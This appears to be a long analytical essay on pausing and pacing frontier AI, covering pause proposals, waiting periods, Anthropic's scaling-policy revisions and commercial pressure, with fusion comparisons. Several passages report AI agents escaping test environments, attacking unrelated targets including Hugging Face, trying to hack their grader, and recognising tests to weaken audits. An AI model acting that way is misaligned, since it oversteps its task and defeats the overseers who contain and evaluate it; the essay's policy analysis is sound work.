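Under coordinated pausing, Anthropic's policy and the common limits, restarting depends on evidence. The delay and the waiting period each end on a set date. A compute cap doesn't stop work completely, so it needs no restart condition.

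*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme for pausing AI development when a model fails safety tests. The company whose model failed would stop training it, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research so that others could not quickly build the same thing. Other companies would learn of the failure from the company itself, a public statement or a shared auditor, and would stop similar work. The company would then isolate the model, find out why it failed and try to make it safer. Alaga and Schuett left open how alike two models must be to count as similar and how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause. Both questions are hard to settle, the second because a low threshold would stop work constantly while a high one would miss dangerous models.

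Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same month, tied the pause to the company's own readiness. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models reached a level before those safeguards were in place. It also promised to test for the next level at least once per fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a company would reach the next test in about nine months without using any more computing power. Anthropic has since removed the commitment to pause.

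Pachocki's common limits are based on OpenAI's loss data, but developers could cross a limit only after meeting a monitoring condition, such as having a successor to the software that reads models' written reasoning. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki expects today's alignment audits to degrade further as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. The condition therefore targets the instrument most likely to fail next. OpenAI staff have said that this is not yet a specific proposal, and Larsen and colleagues point out that it does not specify who would judge whether a company has met the condition.

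A compute cap limits AI research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and move chips from capabilities research to other work. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI systems building better AI systems, by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

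A company can delay internal use of a finished model without pausing training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company send an auditor a hash of each new checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. In an emergency, the auditor could release a specific checkpoint early, for instance to counter another model that was already doing damage. annawang considered also blocking training of the next checkpoint, but rejected the idea because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

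Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a similar wait for US law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. According to the terms quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the wait would apply before anyone uses a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei would also let the government block training runs and releases that it judges to pose an unacceptable risk.

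### What a waiting period delays

A 60-day wait before researchers can use a new model delays their work by less than 60 days, because they carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 50% faster. The work they do in 60 days with the old model would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 20 days. The delay would be about five days if the new model made them only 10% faster, and 40 days if it tripled their speed. A fixed wait therefore holds back a large step much more than a small one, even if nobody measures the size of the step.

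The delays add up over successive AI models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

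These estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high and the assumptions are generous, since they have the wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. By these estimates, the proposed wait would provide only a few months of that unless the agency lengthened it considerably.

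### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI has stopped training twice in 2026, each time after an incident. In July, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, its models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI officials were caught unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

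On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened and tested its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold but continued smaller runs and evaluations. The two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities. The pause does not seem to have delayed Astra for long, since Artificial Analysis published results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

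*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, and that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for about a month.

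During that month OpenAI published guidelines on what developers should document before continuing a large reinforcement-learning run. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. On 23 October the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the restart was based on tighter security controls and a ban on internet access while the strongest models train.

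OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and its announced reasons for restarting were measures it had taken. This is a weaker condition than requiring the new system to pass a test. OpenAI tightened and tested its environments in August, but about a month later a model found an error that the tests had missed. The October rule is easier to check because engineers can look for any route from the training system to the internet. They still have to find every route, and a configuration error opened one in September.

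### Anthropic's delay

No incident prompted Anthropic's pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment.

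The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's own models found many of these issues. Dozens of technical staff had already left the teams that make models more capable, and over 100 more were moving, including several senior leads. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

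The delay was still running in early December. Amodei will extend it if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic therefore decides for itself whether it has met the condition for restarting, and the reported wording sets no numerical threshold. Outside evaluators now have roughly the same access as employees, but in Amodei's September plan their job is to verify, report and help assess. They have no power to block a restart, though they could tell the public if they thought it came too early.

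Estimates of the delay's value differ widely because they measure different things. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both can be right, since Anthropic may release its next model six weeks later and lose customers to a rival while its researchers continue to develop the methods they will use in January.

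Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff can use it during that time. Amodei calls this an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six such waits total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues using the previous model.

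Lifland is more positive, partly because the company gets to practise. The wait is also just long enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon, but would leave little or no time to act on a bad result.

### What a developer must show before restarting

ITER's team can define its restart conditions using physical quantities, such as plasma current or heat load on the wall. For AI, the restart condition is the hardest of the four choices because developers disagree about what would count as evidence.

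Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those regulators require for nuclear plants. Westover expects AI safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to continue, so companies would keep taking the same risks with official approval. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, likewise sees no way to get strong evidence that restarting is safe, and doubts anyone will find one soon.

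OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Models' awareness of being tested further weakens the evidence, and good behavior in a weaker model may not carry over to a stronger one.

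One reply is to set conditions on the equipment around the model, which engineers can inspect. They can check whether a training system has an internet connection, whether monitoring covers every run and whether staff have investigated each earlier incident. OpenAI's guidelines mostly set conditions of this kind, which would have directly addressed the failures of July and September. But these conditions don't show what a model would do if it escaped, so they are adequate only if the containment can hold the next model as well as the current one.

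Pachocki's reply is to make further scaling conditional on the quality of the instruments. A developer would not have to prove that the next model is safe, only that it could detect serious problems if they arose. This is a lower standard, and testers can measure it by planting faults, as researchers did in the 2025 audit experiment. Suppose a company had to find the planted fault in 29 models out of 29. Auditors who catch only 90% of such faults would have less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047), so a pass would be fair evidence that they catch more, but only of faults like the planted ones. Faults that nobody had thought to test for caused most of the surprises in TFTR and Google's quantum chips.

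Lifland agrees that governments can't avoid contested judgements, given the state of the science, but would rather give a government the power to block a model than let companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. His answer doesn't settle what the government should look for. Westover and the AI Futures Project prefer compute caps, which work without any agreement on what is safe. A fixed waiting period doesn't need that agreement either, but it ends on schedule even if testers have found nothing reassuring.

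Combining a fixed wait with a restart condition on containment and monitoring seems better than using either alone. The wait gives evaluators time to look, and the condition gives them grounds to extend it. Amodei's plan comes close, since the agency could lengthen the wait and block a dangerous run, but the plan would need to specify beforehand which results lead to an extension. Otherwise, a company and its regulator would be arguing about the standard while an expensive cluster stood idle.

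### Overhang

Any limit on AI progress tends to create an overhang, which is unused progress that builds up while the limit is in force. A company that isn't allowed to train a better model can still invent ways to train one. When the limit ends, the company can use all of them at once.

The figures in this example are invented. Without a limit, a company's best model gains 2 points a month on a capability index. A limit holds its models at 100 from month 0 to month 12. Research continues at three-quarters of the usual speed because the researchers don't have stronger models to help them. The limit then ends, and the company takes three months to use up the backlog.

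| Month | Score without a limit | Score with the limit | Unused progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 9 |
| 12 | 124 | 100 | 18 |
| 13 | 126 | 108 | 12 |
| 14 | 128 | 116 | 6 |
| 15 | 130 | 124 | 0 |

The limit lasted a year, but by month 15 the company is only three months behind where it would have been without it. Over the last three months its models improve by 8 points a month, four times the normal rate. If evaluators needed two months to study a model, the company's newest model would be 16 points better by the time they finished. A rival that stole the 18 points of unused research in month 12 could make the same jump, and might not have agreed to any limit. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, its sevenfold acceleration in 2026 may have been partly this kind of catch-up.

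Larsen and colleagues argue that the delay can still be worthwhile. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later does more harm than the earlier delay did good. In the example, models reach a score of 110 about eight months later than they would have without the limit. Safety researchers get a full year with models that score 100, which is useful if the important faults are already visible in them.

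Regulators can also lift a limit gradually. If they raised it by 4 points a month from month 12, the company would use up its backlog in month 21, again three months behind, but its models would never improve at more than twice the usual rate. The limit would have to stay in force for another nine months, while the company already knew how to exceed it and lost sales with each month of delay.

Each type of limit allows something different to build up while it applies. A limit on pretraining loss leaves unused algorithms, a compute cap leaves chips that a company could switch back to capabilities research, and a waiting period leaves a finished model. The finished model is released soonest, but little builds up because the wait is short. Limits on research itself reduce the build-up, which is why Larsen and colleagues would add limits on algorithmic progress to Pachocki's proposal, and why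 Stein-Perlman ranks compute caps first and deployment delays next.

The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. Current models show many of the relevant faults, and Amodei calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight. Westover worries about pausing too late. A developer that waits for a dangerous result before stopping has to hope that it measured the danger correctly and can stop in time. AI developers don't know how close they are to accidents they could not recover from, whereas ITER's engineers know roughly which accidents their temporary wall can survive.

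### The case against pausing

The most common objection to pausing is that rivals will not stop. Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A year-long pause by the United States alone could therefore erase that lead.

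Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, and they would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The United States would then lose less of its lead, but it would probably still lose some, since Chinese laboratories also do their own research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* Amodei's own answer that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports tighter export controls on chips for this reason.

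How much the American lead matters depends on how long the safety work will take. If a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei believes, a modest slowdown could fit largely within that lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, longer than any lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, because nobody has yet solved the safety problem.

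Opponents of a pause also warn of the harm it could do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so each year of delay would mean deaths that AI might have prevented. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that the delay would be much longer than intended. On this view, AI advances through steadily cheaper computing and a surge of investment that depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", leaving progress to depend on cheaper computing, which is the slower of the two. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, but he is more open to adjusting the speed and wants a workable definition of that.

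*Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) questions the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. It argues that people will not forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. Fusion's history supports both sides. The large tokamaks of the 1980s still have no larger successor in operation, but NIF slowed down after its failure and later achieved ignition. AI companies also have paying customers, which fusion laboratories never had, so a pause of weeks or months seems unlikely to end their funding, though the effect of a pause of several years is harder to judge.

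Compliance with a pause is difficult to verify, and a company that can't tell whether its rivals have paused has a strong reason to keep going. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, giving an auditor the right to read documents and interview staff, or writing the duty to pause into contracts or law. They also warn that competitors who agree to pause may break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some coordination will need government support.

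Some pause commitments are easier to check than others. Satellite images or electricity use might reveal a very large training run, but not what a company's staff do with a finished model. An auditor with a checkpoint's hash can confirm that a company later deployed the same checkpoint, but not that nobody used it during the wait. The 14-day rule is also hard to check because it depends on the aim of the research, and a tool that finds bugs in training code can serve both safety and capability. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who can watch the work as it happens. They have begun at Anthropic, but the company dropped METR's check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, and any compute cap would depend on that figure.

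## How commercial pressure weakens the stages

When Anthropic dropped METR's check on its compute, outsiders lost a measurement that the company itself considered easy to verify. Companies with customers, investors and rivals can weaken a staged programme in at least five ways, usually without abandoning any stage outright:

- They start the next system before the last one has produced its results.
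- They cut the time for tests.
- They choose milestones that impress outsiders over ones that could expose a fault.
- They withhold measurements.
- They rewrite a pause rule when it is about to bind.

Each of these can also have a good engineering reason, so commercial pressure is hard to prove. The best evidence is usually the timing of a decision, or a record of what managers said when they made it. Public programmes do some of the same things. For example, the US government began building TFTR five years before anyone knew how strong heating affected confinement.

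### Selling power before the demonstration has run

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts company, is building a demonstration tokamak called SPARC and plans to follow it with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia. Google has agreed to buy half of ARC's output, according to Nuclear News' *Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion* (2025). In April 2026, with SPARC about 75% finished, CFS applied to connect ARC to the regional grid. The company has since raised $1 billion and is spending all of it on ARC, including site preparation and contracts for the sites of later plants, according to Fusion Energy Base. SPARC is now about 80% built and should be finished in early to mid 2027.

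Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) has been fairly open about what it still needs to learn. In a set of slides, it sorted SPARC's lessons into two groups (CFS, 2025). On "confirmatory" topics, such as confinement and the behaviour of a burning plasma, the company already expects a particular answer. "Exploratory" topics are those where present solutions don't scale well to ARC or the data are missing, including how to remove heat through the divertor, how to fuel the plasma and how often it will disrupt. According to the same slides, CFS had already begun detailed design of ARC and was moving SPARC's designers over to it.

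A late lesson about fuelling might require only new valves, but one about heat removal could change the shape of the vessel. JET had to shut down for about two years to add a divertor. CFS replies that ARC's design can accommodate late lessons. That is plausible while ARC exists only on paper, but OODA Loop quotes CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as planning to start building ARC "immediately" after SPARC turns on in 2027. TFTR's operators needed about four years from first operation to discover the supershots that rescued their machine. SPARC's confinement may also differ from predictions, since the standard formula is riskier to apply to a small tokamak with a very strong field.

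Google's contract offers some protection, because the companies have tied it to SPARC producing net fusion energy. If Google can withdraw when SPARC falls short, the contract creates a pause point that CFS cannot change alone.

Helion, a company in Washington state, has moved further ahead of its evidence. It compresses plasma in pulses, so tokamak results offer limited help in judging its machines. In 2021 it aimed to demonstrate by 2024 a machine that produces more electricity than it consumes. According to the Wikipedia article *Helion Energy*, the company missed that target and had announced no net production by December 2025. In 2023 it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, and in July 2025 it announced that it had begun work on the site of the plant, Orion (Helion, 2025). A spokesperson told S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025)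 that Polaris, the current prototype, would generate its first electricity later that year.

Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* still gives 2028 for Orion's first operation. In *Helion Energy is building a fusion power plant. Can its technology deliver?*, Pasternack (2026) gives 2029 for power to the grid and reports that some physicists think the company is promising more than it has proved it can do. The two dates may be compatible, because World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant* describes a one-year ramp-up to 50 megawatts.

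The companies have a serious case for overlapping their steps. Few of JET's designers will still be working when ITER starts, but CFS can put the same designers on both of its machines. Private investors also fund several very different designs at once and bear most of the loss if one fails.

Some overlap between stages also saves time even when the results are disappointing. Suppose that designing a plant takes three years and that a demonstration machine needs two years of operation to produce its main results. A company that waits for the results before designing can start building after five years, while one that does both at once can start after three. If the results overturn a third of the design, the second company repeats a year's work but still starts building a year earlier than the first. It loses this advantage if it has already ordered magnets or poured concrete for the old design.

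On this reasoning, CFS is right to design ARC while it builds SPARC, but it would take a much larger risk if it began building ARC before SPARC had run at high power for some time. Helion could write off early site work fairly cheaply. The delivery date in its contract is more of a problem, because it gives the company a reason to finalize Orion's design before it has finished testing Polaris.

### Milestones for investors

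In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees, ten times the temperature of the sun's core (Fortune, 2026). This was a real technical result, but Helion had promised electricity, and a high temperature is only one of the conditions for producing it. Investors and journalists understand a temperature or a qubit count much more easily than a logical error rate, so a company that needs money has reason to prefer milestones that are easy to understand.

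Quantum roadmaps have served this purpose from early on. IonQ, which makes qubits from trapped ions, published a roadmap in December 2020 that measured its future machines in "algorithmic qubits", a unit it had defined. Three months later it announced a plan to go public. The unit took some account of errors, which made it better than a simple count of qubits, but a company that defines its own unit can redefine it. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in September 2025 towards its million-qubit machine. Because it is skipping smaller computers, its investors have to judge it largely by tests of components.

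Start-ups usually need to raise money every year or two. This discourages experiments that would take longer or probably give disappointing results, even if engineers would learn the most from them.

Government programmes can also reward the wrong milestones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has met five milestones in a US Department of Energy programme, three for SPARC and two for ARC, according to its *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. The two for ARC were an early design and a technology roadmap. Officials can check whether such documents are sensible, but no measurement on SPARC could have made the company miss those two milestones.

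Anyone who has to justify a budget is tempted to pursue milestones that look impressive, and commercial competition strengthens that temptation. ITER is publicly funded, but its 2016 plan scheduled a largely symbolic first plasma years before the machine would be complete. Its members were paying billions and presumably wanted something to show for it. JET's team, also publicly funded, made its 16-megawatt shot mainly to beat Princeton.

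### Less time for tests

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed the company's executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees add, in a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), that the company introduced no further security measures. This is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, because the executives themselves gave the release date as the reason.

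The reported employee warnings don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has slowed some development and is strengthening its test environments. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026). Customers waited until mid-November for its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra.

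In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

A short test can miss faults that a longer one would probably find. Suppose a tester finds a certain fault in a model once every 200 working days on average. Ten testers have a 22% chance of finding it in five days (1 − e^(−50/200)) and a 95% chance in 60 days. Adding testers can make up for lost time in this example, but not when one finding depends on another or when the experiment itself is slow.

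Anthropic faced a slow experiment of this kind in biology. Its models passed quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but those tests didn't show whether the models would help someone make a weapon, so the company supported a large laboratory trial to find out. Anthropic (2026) reports that such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Nobody shortened this trial, but its results still came too late to guide the step it was meant to inform.

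Spending commitments make it more expensive to wait. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, or about $20 billion every six weeks. A pause in training would not waste all of this, because the company could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But companies sign such contracts expecting to sell better models, and they have to pay whether or not those models are ready.

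Public shareholders add to the expectations. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a prospectus that set out a path to a value above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors knew about the risk when they paid for the growth.

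### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented example of a company changing its own pause rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the old wording, in which Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

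A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

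The table lists the changes that matter most for pausing. Most come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of three; broader exception for rivals' conduct |
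| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust may request outside reviews |
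| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; disclosure of each redaction |

Some of the early changes came when a requirement was approaching or had just been missed. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It doubled the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was trivial and the reason for the change may well be sound, but the company loosened the rule just after breaking it.

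In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. The same month, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might try to steal a model. It argued that few employees could steal one, and that misuse was more likely to come from outsiders tricking a model than from theft.

The events of February 2026 are stronger evidence. Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only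 a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer committed to making the documented case, although it recommended that all developers make a similar one.

A rewrite that large must have taken more than two weeks, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's risks anyway. Still, the company dropped a requirement shortly before it would have taken effect.

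### The reason about competitors

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case that others should act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards would be very hard for a company to achieve alone. For example, it cited a RAND report in which security against the most capable states was described as "currently not possible".

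Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if it paused while competitors went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures.

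Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. In this table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
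| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Match them, and delay as needed to do so |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | None, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The policy does not list the last situation, the one a close race is most likely to produce. The promises therefore apply mainly when Anthropic is comfortably ahead or everyone is being careful, which is when commercial pressure is weakest.

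Williams and Freund identify a related change in the starting point of Anthropic's policy. The old policy began with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could end in the same place, but the starting point matters a good deal because somebody has to justify each departure from it.

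### GovAI's analysis and the critics

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0, then came to a more favourable view. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report that admits a high risk and defends the release will not. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Eleven companies had adopted similar policies after Anthropic's first.

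Williams and Freund, however, had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy had a similar flaw, since a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason not to notice reaching it. Williams and Freund prefer the third option and consider the new risk reports and published goals valuable, though Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

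Critics mainly accuse Anthropic of letting people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly accepts this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Other critics think the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Distrust had grown by November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that month that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

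The later revisions are mixed. The oversight trust can now request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The biological threshold now covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, where version 3.0 required something far worse. But it also became narrower in another way, because a model must now be able to replace scarce experts, and significantly helping a team is no longer enough.

The timing of the July change to the threshold for AI research makes it harder to defend. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Version 3.4 specifies that the threshold is not crossed if the overall pace stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue instead of accelerating out of control. That is a fair argument,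 but the company made the change shortly before its August risk report, which put the acceleration just below a factor of two. Crossing the threshold would also have obliged Anthropic to seek outside review of any heavily redacted report.

On balance, the record supports the charge that Anthropic rewrote its pause rule as the rule came close to forcing a pause, at least for safeguards it had yet to build. It did not weaken the safeguards already in place in February 2026. Anthropic can still pause without the promise, and nine months after dropping it, the company delayed its next model though no rule required it to. But outsiders can no longer say in advance when Anthropic ought to stop.

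### Measurements kept private

Publishing measurements may help a company's rivals, so withholding them is often the simplest commercial decision. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports to protect intellectual property and for legal, safety and privacy reasons. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. But it now has to show the full text to only 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance used to see it. The company says it made this change because it has grown and some of the material is sensitive.

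Even with redactions, these reports disclose more than most companies publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers an unreleased model as well as public ones. It lists limits of its analysis, including the possibilities that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to omit such doubts.

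OpenAI released its models' losses even though they were valuable to competitors, which is stronger evidence that companies sometimes resist this pressure. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, so one company's disclosure can make it easier for another to follow. Neither company released the data and recipes that outsiders would need to repeat the measurements.

### Investors and delay

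Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% as the market opened on 30 November 2026, when the company announced its delay of at least six weeks. They were up 12% later in the day, according to Europa Press' *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026). This suggests that investors don't punish every delay.

A short delay costs a company little, though. Suppose investors discount future profits by 10% a year. Pushing all of a company's profits back by six weeks would then lower its value by about 1%, and a year's delay would lower it by 9%, before counting customers lost to rivals. Other news can easily outweigh a 1% loss, and Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise therefore suggests that a company can afford a delay of some weeks, but it is little evidence about a delay of a year.

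The evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. Altman said in September that the company would postpone its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which implies that public shareholders would make such decisions harder. But private investors also expect growth, and Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

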